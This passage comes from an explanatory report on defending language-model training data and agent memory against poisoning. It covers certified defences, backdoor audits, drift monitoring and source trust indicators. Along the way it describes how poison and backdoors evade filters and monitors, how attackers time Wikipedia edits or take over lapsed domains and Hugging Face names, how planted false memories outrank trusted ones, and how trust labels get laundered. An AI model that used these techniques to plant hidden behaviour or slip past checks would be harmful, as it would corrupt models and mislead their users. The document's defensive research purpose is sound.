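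Filters that judge one document at a time are unlikely to catch this kind of signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in frequency. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So part of the signal can be a slight excess of some ordinary numbers. No single sequence would reveal this excess, but comparing the whole dataset with a clean model's output might.

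Some training methods involve no suspicious dataset to inspect, so the developer has to examine the teacher model instead. Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text while the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next token. The preference spread more consistently this way, and with less training.

Animal preferences are harmless, and most of these models were small. But *Phantom Transfer* reports that deliberate poisoning survived all 11 of the data-level defences it tested, including some that were unrealistically strong.

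### Defences that come with a proof

All the methods so far are heuristic, which means that they rely on assumptions about what clean data or an attack looks like. *UTrace* (2024) contrasts them with certified defences, which prove a limit on how much any attack of a given size can change a model's predictions. Most of these train a large number of models. The best-known method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), has three steps:

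1. Split the training data into separate parts, with each example in only one part.
2. Train a model on each part.
3. Let all the models vote on each answer.

One poisoned example can then affect only one model. In the worst case, it switches that model's vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, no attacker who changes *k* examples can alter the result as long as:

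V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31. The lead is 39 votes, so up to 19 changes to the data provably can't alter the answer. The developer doesn't have to know what the poison looks like or whether there is any. The answer may still be wrong, though. If most websites wrongly give 1887 as the year the bridge opened, the models will reliably vote for 1887.

Language models are harder to certify because each word they write affects the words that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker can't change the text at all, and validity means that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 101 models vote on the next word, with 45 for one harmless word, 40 for another, 15 for a third, and 1 for a dangerous word. Changing three training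 examples could be enough to make the second word win instead of the first, so stability is weak. An attacker would have to change at least 28 examples to make the dangerous word win.

Ghitu and Wicker tested guarantees against tampering with fine-tuning data. They certified the validity of an AI agent's commands to other software even when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. In another test, with nine changed examples, the validity guarantee held for at least 20 tokens in more than 90% of outputs. Stability guarantees for models trained on people's preferences reached only 8 tokens, much less than a typical answer.

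The method doesn't add much computation to training, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Using the system takes a lot of computation, since many models have to process every request. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes it faster but weakens the guarantee.

The method would be very hard to apply to pretraining. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models, and with exactly 501, all of them would have to agree. If the developer divided 1 trillion tokens among 501 models, each would get about 2 billion. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of only about 100 million parameters, far too small for a modern assistant.

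It is also unclear how much these methods help against backdoors. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) argues that methods based on splitting the data can't account for backdoor attacks, and instead calculates limits on what poisoned data can do during ordinary training. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, however, splitting and voting reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to less than 6%. Resisting the attacks tested doesn't prove that a system would resist every trigger. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also aims to certify standard training without splitting the data.

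### Raising the attacker's costs

Filters can be worth running even if some poison gets through, because they force an attacker to produce more of it. If a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset has to supply about 5,000. Even the filters in Graf and colleagues' study of website comments, which weren't designed for security, let only 5.5% of pages through, so an attacker would have to try about 18 times as many.

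This argument is strong when attackers can't see the filters or test their text against them, but weaker when they can, as Koh and colleagues' results show. Even then, avoiding detection takes knowledge and effort, and it may limit what the poison can do. Developers can make evasion harder by keeping some of their filters secret, although the details could leak.

After training, auditors can check the model for poisoning that the filters missed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of this work for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The teams in IARPA's programme mainly used two methods to find backdoors. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the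 hidden behaviour, was arguably more successful but takes a lot of computation.

Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting backdoors in large language models, which have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to search. They also found that clean models can develop weaknesses similar to backdoors by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so an audit may not be able to tell a flaw from an attack. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where models came from, filtering while the model is in use, and continuous monitoring.

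Subliminal learning may be easier to audit than an ordinary backdoor, because the same trait can spread through unrelated data. Egan and colleagues use this in a method called STIFLE, which doesn't require the auditor to know what the trait is. The suspect teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the auditor trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each one. Each copy's weights change in a different way depending on its task, but the trait should push all of them in roughly the same direction. The auditor estimates that direction as:

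û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less importance to changes that vary a lot and more to those that stay the same. The auditor can then exaggerate the resulting direction in a model and see how its behaviour changes. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, versions with the direction exaggerated began mentioning the hidden favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

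The method always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on animal preferences, which show up in answers to ordinary questions, whereas a backdoor's effects could fail to appear until someone used its trigger. *Phantom Transfer* tested other kinds of audit, which sometimes detected that a model had been poisoned but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

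## Why check continuously rather than periodically?

Dataversity's article recommends continuous rather than periodic validation, but it doesn't explain what the extra checks would find. A repeated check can find something new only if something has changed since the last one.

### What can change after a check

After a developer checks the museum's page and stores a copy, the page, the copy, or what people know about threats can change. Each kind of change needs a different check.

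| What changes | Example | Check to repeat | What the check can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source | A stranger takes over the museum's domain and rewrites the page | Re-crawl: download the page again and compare it with the stored copy | An error that was on the page from the start |
| The stored copy | An intruder edits the file in the developer's storage | Hash check: recompute the hash and compare it with the signed value | Anything wrong before the first hash |
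| Knowledge of threats | Researchers publish a better detector, or news about a bad source | Re-scan: run the new detector or search over the old files | Poison that nobody can recognise yet |

Running the same filter with the same settings over unchanged files gives the same result each time. If a museum's page passed in March with the wrong year in it, it will pass again in September. A frozen, hashed collection therefore needs no repeated content checks until detection methods improve or the developer learns something new about one of its sources. Until then, the developer only has to check the hashes when a training run reads the files.

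When such news arrives, it is worth re-scanning the whole collection once, even if no file has changed. LAION, for example, withdrew its LAION-5B dataset after outside researchers found illegal images through a list that had been public for more than a year. A newly published detector may need work before it can be used in a re-scan. In IARPA's programme, Reese and colleagues found that methods for detecting backdoors in image models often failed on language models.

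### How often would an audit see the change?

Suppose someone alters a live page and the change lasts *d* hours. An auditor visits the page every *T* hours, at times unrelated to the change. The chance that a visit falls while the change is live is:

P = min(1, d/T)

Vandalism on English Wikipedia lasts 2.5 hours on average, according to Carlini and colleagues. An audit run monthly, or every 720 hours, would have about a 0.35% chance (2.5/720) of detecting an edit that lasts that long.

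| Time between audits | Edit live for 2.5 hours | Edit live for a day | Lapsed domain, held for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 0.35% | 3.3% | 100% |
| A week | 1.5% | 14% | 100% |
| A day | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| An hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To be sure of seeing an edit that lasts only 2.5 hours, an auditor who checks monthly would have to check every 2.5 hours instead, or 288 times as often. Monthly checks are enough to catch a lapsed domain.

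But a short-lived edit harms the model only if the crawler copies the page while the edit is live. A crawler that visits once a month has the same 0.35% chance of doing so. If it does copy the bad text, a separate monthly audit of the live page would still have only a 0.35% chance of encountering it, whereas a check on the downloaded copy would always examine it. Hourly audits would encounter every such edit, but about 287 in 288 of them would never have reached the training data. A developer with a limited budget should therefore check every copy once, on arrival, before paying for frequent visits to the source.

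This advice doesn't work as well for lists of image addresses, because each developer downloads a separate copy that the curator never sees. The curator can only re-crawl the addresses, and the results are hard to use because so many images change. By August 2022, 4.2 million of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had also changed hands and found very few. A change of ownership is therefore a much better reason to investigate than a changed image.

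### Waiting before use

Re-crawling can also help if the developer waits long enough for others to correct a page. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar delay for Wikipedia snapshots to prevent frontrunning. Wikipedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a set time, apply any corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then publish it. It would ignore corrections from anyone else, because an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

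The researchers estimate that lengthening the wait from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism reverted in time from 50% to 90%. This estimate is based only on edits that somebody eventually reverted, so it leaves out vandalism that nobody noticed. A delay gives reviewers more time, but it doesn't help against an edit that looks right to them.

Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order. At present it copies them in order of their identification numbers, which takes nearly a day for the English edition and makes the time of each copy predictable. If the order were random and the process took 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place until an unknown moment:

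share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

This assumes that attackers can't predict the order and don't use other accounts to restore edits that volunteers remove. It also applies the volunteers' average correction time of 2.5 hours to every article, although an attacker could choose quiet articles or a language with few moderators.

The average looks too low. If 10% of vandalism lasts more than a day, as the figures for delay imply, those edits alone contribute at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost nothing for the others. The true average is probably longer, and the protected share is probably somewhat below 90%.

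A random order would prevent anyone from timing an edit to land seconds before the copy, when it would almost always get in. Carlini and colleagues expected only 6.5% of edits to get into a snapshot under the present system, which is less than the unprotected 10%, but they made cautious assumptions, including that the attacker was unsure of the exact time of the copy.

Most websites have no volunteers monitoring changes. A developer could still build in a delay by holding newly crawled pages for two weeks, then downloading them again and comparing the versions. This would expose a false date that a museum's staff had corrected the same afternoon, but not a spam comment that nobody removed or a domain takeover that was still in place two weeks later. It would also mean that the model's news was always two weeks old.

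### A working design

A continuous validation system can wait for events instead of running all the time. One possible design uses four triggers:

| Trigger | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| New data arrive | Hashes, provenance record, content filters, comparison with earlier batches | Quarantine the batch |
| A training run is about to start | The database's certificate and the hash of every file | Stop the run and audit the database |
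| A domain in the records changes owner | Comparison of pages crawled before and after the change | Quarantine the later pages |
| Someone reports a new threat | Re-scan with a new detector, or a search for the named source | Quarantine the matches and look up which models trained on them |

Quarantine means moving data to storage that no training job can read. The NSA and its partners advise against storing suspicious data at all, which is simpler but would leave investigators with nothing to examine and no way to restore good data after a false alarm. Keeping the data in a separate store, with a note of which detector flagged it and why, seems a sensible compromise.

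*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for checking training data at Meta. The company retrains many of its models every few hours or days on the latest data, and engineers often need longer than that to fix a bug. Testing each new model on held-out examples isn't enough to catch bad data, because those examples usually come from the same batch as the training data. The system summarises each day's data, compares the summary with those of earlier days, and alerts engineers to bad data so they can keep models trained on it out of use.

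A simple way to set the alert threshold is to calculate a normal range from the past week:

normal range = average of the last 7 days ± z × standard deviation

A higher *z* results in fewer false alarms but more missed problems. Meta's method also groups related measurements so that one fault doesn't look like many. In a test on Instagram data, its alerts were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. However, Shankar and colleagues built it to catch bugs, not bad data that someone has deliberately kept within the normal range.

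If an alarm comes after a bad model has gone into use, the developer has to roll back to a version saved before the suspect data arrived, because correcting the source isn't enough. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release with broken sound. A model retrained on the faulty data adapts to it, so its performance drops again once engineers fix the sound. The developer also has to exclude the bad batch from later training, or the next run will bring the problem back.

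### Systems that keep learning from users

Frequent checks matter most when a model updates itself frequently. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated 127 deployments of small language models, each lasting between two weeks and a year. Every day the model attempted 30 tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop. In most runs, it then trained overnight on the attempts that a "judge" accepted as successful.

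One judge, a separate model that read users' reactions, misclassified polite dismissals as approval. Three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night's training, so a monthly audit would have come four weeks too late. Across 97 two-week runs, final performance tended to be worse when more of the accepted examples were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81).

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed near the best achievable result for two weeks, but performance had declined by day 60 because the strict filter accepted too few examples, although those it accepted were still clean. In another test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge classified their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the accepted examples were failures for which the customers had thanked the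 model, so checking the same reactions more often wouldn't have helped.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to harm the model, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. But *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that feedback data usually come from users "in the wild", who may include attackers. A hostile user could praise bad answers, which supports checking feedback before every update, even small ones.

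### Two measures of drift

To compare a new batch with older data, monitoring software often uses the population stability index (PSI). It sorts both sets into bins and adds up the differences:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Here *p* is a bin's share of the reference data and *q* its share of the new batch. Suppose a developer sorts documents by length:

| Length | Reference data (*p*) | New batch (*q*) | (q − p) × ln(q/p) |
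|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| 200–499 words | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 500–999 words | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 1,000 words or more | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |

The total is 0.23. A common threshold is 0.2, so this batch would raise an alarm, mainly because of the extra long documents.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance needs no bins. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

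D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of reference documents with at most *x* words, and G(x) is the same share for the new batch. In the example, 70% of the reference documents have fewer than 500 words, compared with 50% of the new ones, so D is at least 0.20.

Whether a distance of 0.20 is alarming depends on the amount of data. With 200 documents in each set, chance alone would produce a distance above about 0.14 only 5% of the time. With a million in each, that threshold falls to about 0.002, so a standard test would flag differences that don't matter. At that scale, the developer has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

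PSI has the opposite problem, because its usual threshold ignores batch size. With a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of bins − 1) / batch size. For 10 bins and 50 records, that is 0.18, almost enough for an alarm. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it averaged 1.6 days with alarms, and with larger batches it almost never raised one. The KS test averaged 0.4 days or fewer with false alarms at every batch size, and it also detected strong drift on up to 90% of days.

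This was a small study of one dataset with 14 features. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it.

Neither measure is likely to detect a small amount of poisoned data. If someone added 250 long documents to a collection of 1 billion with the lengths above, the PSI would be less than a trillionth. Drift measures are useful for detecting a faulty filter or a large influx of new material, but a backdoor may need far too few documents to change them noticeably.

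### Slow attacks and sudden accidents

Experiments on gradual poisoning show that gradual change can come from an attack, although the agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learned from recent data what normal network traffic looked like. The simulated attacker added traffic beforehand so that the detector would accept a later attack as normal.

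On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. It missed 24% when the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 10% for one week, and 50% when the attacker added 5% a week for three weeks, a slower method the researchers called "Boiling Frog". *BEBP* (2018) used a similar approach against intrusion detection systems, slightly shifting the boundary of what those systems classified as normal with each round of retraining.

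A range based on the past week has the same weakness, because the attacker's documents shift it. Suppose the share of documents about one company grows by 5% a week, and an alarm sounds when growth reaches 10%. If the developer only compares each week with the last, the alarm will never sound. Measured against a fixed reference, the growth passes 10% in the second week and reaches 63% in the tenth. Developers should therefore make both comparisons, although a fixed reference will also raise alarms about harmless changes in what people write.

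Shankar and colleagues write that at Meta, engineering bugs almost always corrupt some part of the data, and a bug can appear overnight. Attackers can also exploit the assumptions behind monitoring. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how they could hide poisoned data within genuine drift, or cause a false alarm while the data are stable.

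The rule is partly right, because crude attacks can be easier to notice. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that adding more poison sometimes made an attack less successful, because the drift detector learned to separate the poisoned samples. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), a screen caught aggressive poisoning but was less effective against stealthier versions. Monitoring for sudden changes is worthwhile because it forces attackers to be slower or subtler, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that there is no attack.

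For language models, the choice of what to monitor also matters. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that kept training on poisoned text gave false answers with fluent justifications before their language began to break down. Monitoring general writing quality would therefore have caught the problem late. Testing specific facts would be more likely to catch it early.

Researchers have done less work on gradual poisoning of large models. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists it as a subject for future research. It is also unclear how much existing work applies to models that developers retrain only occasionally. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that earlier poisoning studies in that field focused on detectors that learn continuously, while many operators train theirs on stored data and update them periodically.

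### The case against constant checking

The most practical objection to continuous checking is that people stop reading the alerts. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate on 50 sources produces about 6 false alarms a year if it runs monthly and about 180 if it runs daily. Meta's engineers used to get an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature dropped by more than 30%. They got so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method.

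A daily report is less useful than a monthly one if everybody ignores it. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, one engineer described colleagues "getting bombed with these alerts". A later interview study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that when an engineer who had set the limits by hand left the team, others had trouble working out what the limits meant.

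Frequent checks can also help an attacker. If contributors learn within minutes whether the system has accepted their data, they can keep adjusting a poisoned example until it passes. Developers can prevent some of this by delaying results or not giving reasons for a rejection. An attacker who can trigger false alarms at will may also wear out the staff before submitting poisoned data.

Finally, re-running a fixed detector on the same documents won't catch poison it missed the first time. If it misses 5% of poisoned documents, it will still miss the same 5% after ten runs. A developer who can afford to re-scan a frozen collection every night would do better to spend the money on a different detector, or on people to read the quarantined documents.

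## What do trust indicators for sources show, and how do they fail?

Developers judge documents partly by where they came from, because content checks miss errors that look like ordinary text and nobody can look up every fact in a billion documents. A trust indicator is an observable sign that people use to judge a source without inspecting all its content. Each indicator measures something fairly narrow, and people tend to infer more from it than it measures.

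| Indicator | What it measures | What people take it to mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain age and reputation | How long an address has existed and who links to it | The owner is reliable | The owner may have sold the domain or let it lapse |
| Editorial review | Someone other than the writer can reject or correct the text | The text is right | Reviewers miss plausible errors and may not read comments or paid articles |
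| Publisher identity | Who controls an account | A known organisation stands behind the data | A stranger can register an abandoned name or a similar one |
| Popularity on a dataset hub | Downloads and likes | Many people have checked the data | Automated traffic inflates the count, and most users check nothing |
| Curator certification | What the curator knew when signing | The dataset is clean | The data, or knowledge of threats, can change afterwards |
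| Content credentials | Which device or program signed a file, and the edits it recorded | The picture is true | The device may sign something it shouldn't |
| Agreement between sites | How many sites carry the same claim | Several people have confirmed it | The sites may copy one another or share an owner |

### Old domains with new owners

A 15-year-old domain with links from universities is less likely to host spam than one registered last week. But a domain's reputation passes to any new owner, a problem Carlini and colleagues call residual trust. They cite earlier cases in which attackers spread malware or stole data through the lapsed domains of defunct banks or through domains from which other websites still loaded software. New owners can also take over the domain's email addresses, so a message from one of those addresses no longer shows that the previous owner sent it.

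The padlock in a browser shows only that the connection goes to whoever controls the domain now, even if the domain has changed hands. When the researchers bought lapsed domains for their study, they also got the valid security certificates that make the padlock appear.

Registration records are more useful, but they can falsely indicate a change of owner or fail to show a real one. Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks on a dataset of 3.3 million images and found three domains with changed images and a new registration date. Two of them still had their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and later renewed it. A domain sold before it expires normally keeps its original creation date, so a developer who checked only the domain's age would miss the sale.

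### What an editor has read

Editorial review is better evidence than age because someone has had the chance to object. Its strength depends on what the reviewers read and when. On English Wikipedia, about 32% of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues studied came more than an hour after the bad edit. A newspaper's editors may check every article but leave the comments to software, and some publications sell space for articles that look much like their own.

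Relying on a few well-reviewed sources also makes errors in each one matter more. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, so there was little other text to offset any error that Wikipedia's editors missed.

### Names on dataset hubs

Developers get many of their datasets and models from hubs, especially Hugging Face. An item's address there consists of the publisher's account name and the item's name, so developers can easily take the account name as proof of who published it.

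*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, shows that this proof can expire. After an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Software that requested the model by name would then download the replacement.

When a model moves to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' code keeps working and they have no reason to update it. But if the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, a model the stranger posts at the old address takes precedence over the redirect.

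Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google and Microsoft and in thousands of open-source projects, some of them very popular. To test the risk, they registered some of these names and uploaded replacement models containing hidden code. Both companies' platforms deployed the replacements, and the code gave the researchers access to the systems running them. They later removed the code. Some of the abandoned models in Google's catalogue still had a green check mark, which showed that Google had verified that the model would run on its platform, but not who controlled the account. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared.

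These tests covered only models. Datasets plausibly have the same weakness because Hugging Face names them in the same way, but Saraf and Balassiano didn't demonstrate it. For both models and datasets, they advise developers to request one exact saved version by its identifier, which a stranger's replacement won't have, or to keep a private copy after checking it.

A stranger can also imitate a publisher that still exists. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts whose names match or resemble those of known organisations. A version identifier offers no protection if the developer copied it from the impostor's page, so someone has to confirm at least once, through the organisation's own website, that the account is genuine.

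### Popular and unchecked

A dataset's popularity is somewhat useful as a trust indicator because more users might notice a problem, but the number of downloads doesn't show how many people examined the data. The illegal images in LAION-5B came to light only more than a year after its release.

Download counts can be misleading. When Carlini and colleagues monitored their lapsed domains, they received requests for images in Conceptual Captions from 2,401 internet addresses a month, but only 64 of those addresses behaved like someone downloading the dataset. The rest seemed to be other visitors and automated crawlers. These requests went to websites, not to a dataset hub, but a hub that counted every request would have the same problem. Someone could also inflate the count on purpose to make a dataset look popular.

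Download counts can also understate a dataset's influence. The largest image collections had fewer direct downloads than some smaller ones, partly because people use subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A problem in the large collection would spread to its subsets, whose users are not counted in the large collection's downloads.

### Is the host itself safe?

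Everyone who downloads from a hub also trusts it not to serve altered files. In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

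Hugging Face said it had verified that its published software packages were clean, but for public datasets it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. That is reassuring to the extent that the company could have detected a change, and its statement doesn't include that information. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an analysis on a personal website, a technical report of 27 July added findings about customers' content to the account, and later edits corrected the description of the datasets.

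A developer with a hash or copy of the dataset from before July could compare it with the current file, but other developers have to rely on the host's investigation.

### A certificate with a date on it

The NSA and its partners ask curators to certify, "to the best of their ability", that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. The supplier's certificate described earlier is narrower, covering only *known* compromised data. No curator could guarantee that a billion web pages are free of malicious or inaccurate material, so in practice the curator's certificate is only as reliable as their ability to check the data.

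A dataset's certificate can also go out of date almost immediately. COYO-700M already depended on some lapsed domains on the day of its release, so a certificate issued that day would have covered images that anyone could replace by registering those domains.

Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies more usefully suggest that curators describe their filtering methods and provide test results. A buyer learns little from being told that a dataset is clean, but can question, and perhaps repeat, a test in which a named filter caught 90% of planted test documents.

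### Cameras that sign pictures

Content credentials are meant to establish trust in individual files, so that where a file was found matters less. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Cameras that support the standard sign each photograph at capture, and editing software can add signed records of later changes.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could be made to sign a picture that included an image from a camera without C2PA signing. The resulting picture passed authentication checks. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*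 (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued.

The cryptography had worked as designed, but the camera had signed something it shouldn't have. Revoking the certificates was probably the only safe response, but it cast doubt on honest photographers' pictures as well as any false ones. A credential's status can therefore change after a developer receives the file. Someone who checked a Nikon picture on 1 September and stored only the word "valid" would have no reason to check it again. The record should include the certificate and the date of the check, so that software can find the affected files when a manufacturer revokes a certificate.

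The feature was officially still in beta, and one faulty product doesn't discredit the standard. But even a camera that works perfectly can take a genuine photograph of a staged scene or of a fake picture on a screen.

Developers can infer almost nothing yet from a missing credential. Canon (2026) announced in May that it was introducing its own system for news organisations, initially for two camera models in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most genuine photographs, including nearly all those already in training sets, will lack credentials for years. A filter that required credentials would leave a small collection dominated by professional news pictures.

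### When many sites agree

For crawled data, the NSA and its partners recommend relying on agreement between websites, which works only if the sites are independent. Suppose that each website has a one in ten chance of giving the wrong year for the bridge. The chance that three independent sites are all wrong is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If two of the sites copied the third, the chance is still 0.1, because the extra pages add no evidence. In the deduplication example, all 12 copies of the museum's paragraph had the same mistake, so a rule that required ten websites to agree would have accepted 1887.

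Copying is often easy to spot when the wording is the same, but a paraphrase hides it. Developers can look for other signs that sites aren't independent, such as shared owners, shared servers, or articles that always appear within minutes of each other. An operator who wants the sites to look separate can avoid most of these signs, at some expense. Carlini and colleagues compare this to a problem in blockchains, where a voting system fails if one person can easily create many voters. They also point out that a workable rule depends on how the developer uses the content. Software can match an image with its caption fairly easily, but deciding whether two essays agree is much harder.

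The Pravda network is the best-known example of a large group of sites that could simulate agreement. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages, and a rule that counted domains would treat them as 150 sources. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A study published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of only 5%, though 8% of answers referred to a Pravda site, mainly on subjects that few reliable sources had covered. The two teams asked different questions of different chatbots, so both figures could be accurate.

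Neither result shows that the network has altered a model through its *training* data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and one that links to a Pravda article has most likely retrieved it that way. The operator can fix this by blocking the site. Blocking would not help if the model had learned the claim in training, because it could then repeat the claim without searching. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test models with search turned off. Even then, a model that repeats a common false claim might have learned it from another source.

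Agreement between sources also works badly as an indicator for little-known facts. The museum may be the only organisation that has written about its bridge, so a developer who requires several sources will discard its page even if the year is right.

### Ranking by trust

Software can rank sources by how trusted they are instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. The most detailed test of this idea used the memory of AI agents, the stored notes that an agent searches for information from earlier conversations. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how much of a memory's usefulness survives when somebody adds false statements to it. He works for the company that makes the memory system he tested, but most of his results are unfavourable to it.

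He used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false exchange put the number at 15. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the total, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

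The system screens everything before storing it. In a separate test, this screening caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in outside content but blocked none of the 360 false memories. That isn't surprising, because nothing in the sentence about playlists shows that the number is wrong.

The remaining defence was the ranking. The system gives each memory a score:

score = (wₛ × similarity) + (wₜ × trust) + other terms

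Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and wₛ and wₜ are weights that the system's designers choose. Trust depends on the channel through which the memory arrived. It is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory can outrank one of the user's own only if its similarity is higher by more than:

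0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With the company's shipped weights (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60), this margin is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, easily enough to overcome it. Accuracy with this ranking was 31.7%, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with no defence.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. He tried this setting in three situations:

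| What came through untrusted channels | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the stronger ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false memories and a larger amount of harmless chat | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The true answers, with no false memories at all | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The result in the second row makes the method look better than it is. None of the harmless chat contained an answer to a question, so removing it also removed distractions. In the third situation, the ranking excluded every true answer from the 15 memories that the agent retrieved for each question. The agent usually said that it didn't know, which is better than a confident mistake but makes the memory almost useless.

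The stronger ranking also seems to have filtered out harmless untrusted text more thoroughly than poisoned text. In the first situation, false memories fell from 20% to 8.8% of what the agent retrieved. In the second, harmless untrusted chat fell from 6.56% to zero. This is probably because the false memories were written to match the questions.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for a trust score added to similarity, because any weight strong enough to stop an attacker also excludes legitimate material from untrusted sources. His arithmetic supports the general point, but he measured only two weights, and one between them could work better. The third situation is also an extreme case. He estimates that if a tenth of the useful evidence came through untrusted channels, the agent would be unable to answer about a tenth of the questions it otherwise could.

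He proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted, which would leave room for some honest outside material whatever its score, but he hasn't built this. The limit would have to be tight, since 20% of 15 memories is three, which would have let in all three false memories for each question.

### Labels that lose their history

Karunanidhi's tests assume that an attacker can't change a memory's trust label. Louck disputes that assumption in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which describes how material can lose its untrusted label as it passes through a system, a process Louck calls laundering. An agent might summarise an untrusted web page and store the summary as its own note, or a trusted tool might repeat the page's claim. An attacker might also arrange for a second source to confirm the claim.

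Louck proposes recording the material's origin when it first arrives and attaching that record to everything derived from it. The trust level can rise only if the user approves a particular action or at least two independent, trusted parties confirm the information. A company's internal register and its bank would count as two, but two copies of one web page wouldn't. Karunanidhi accepts that his own proposal needs something like this, because a limit on untrusted memories does nothing if the labels are wrong.

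### From memory to training data

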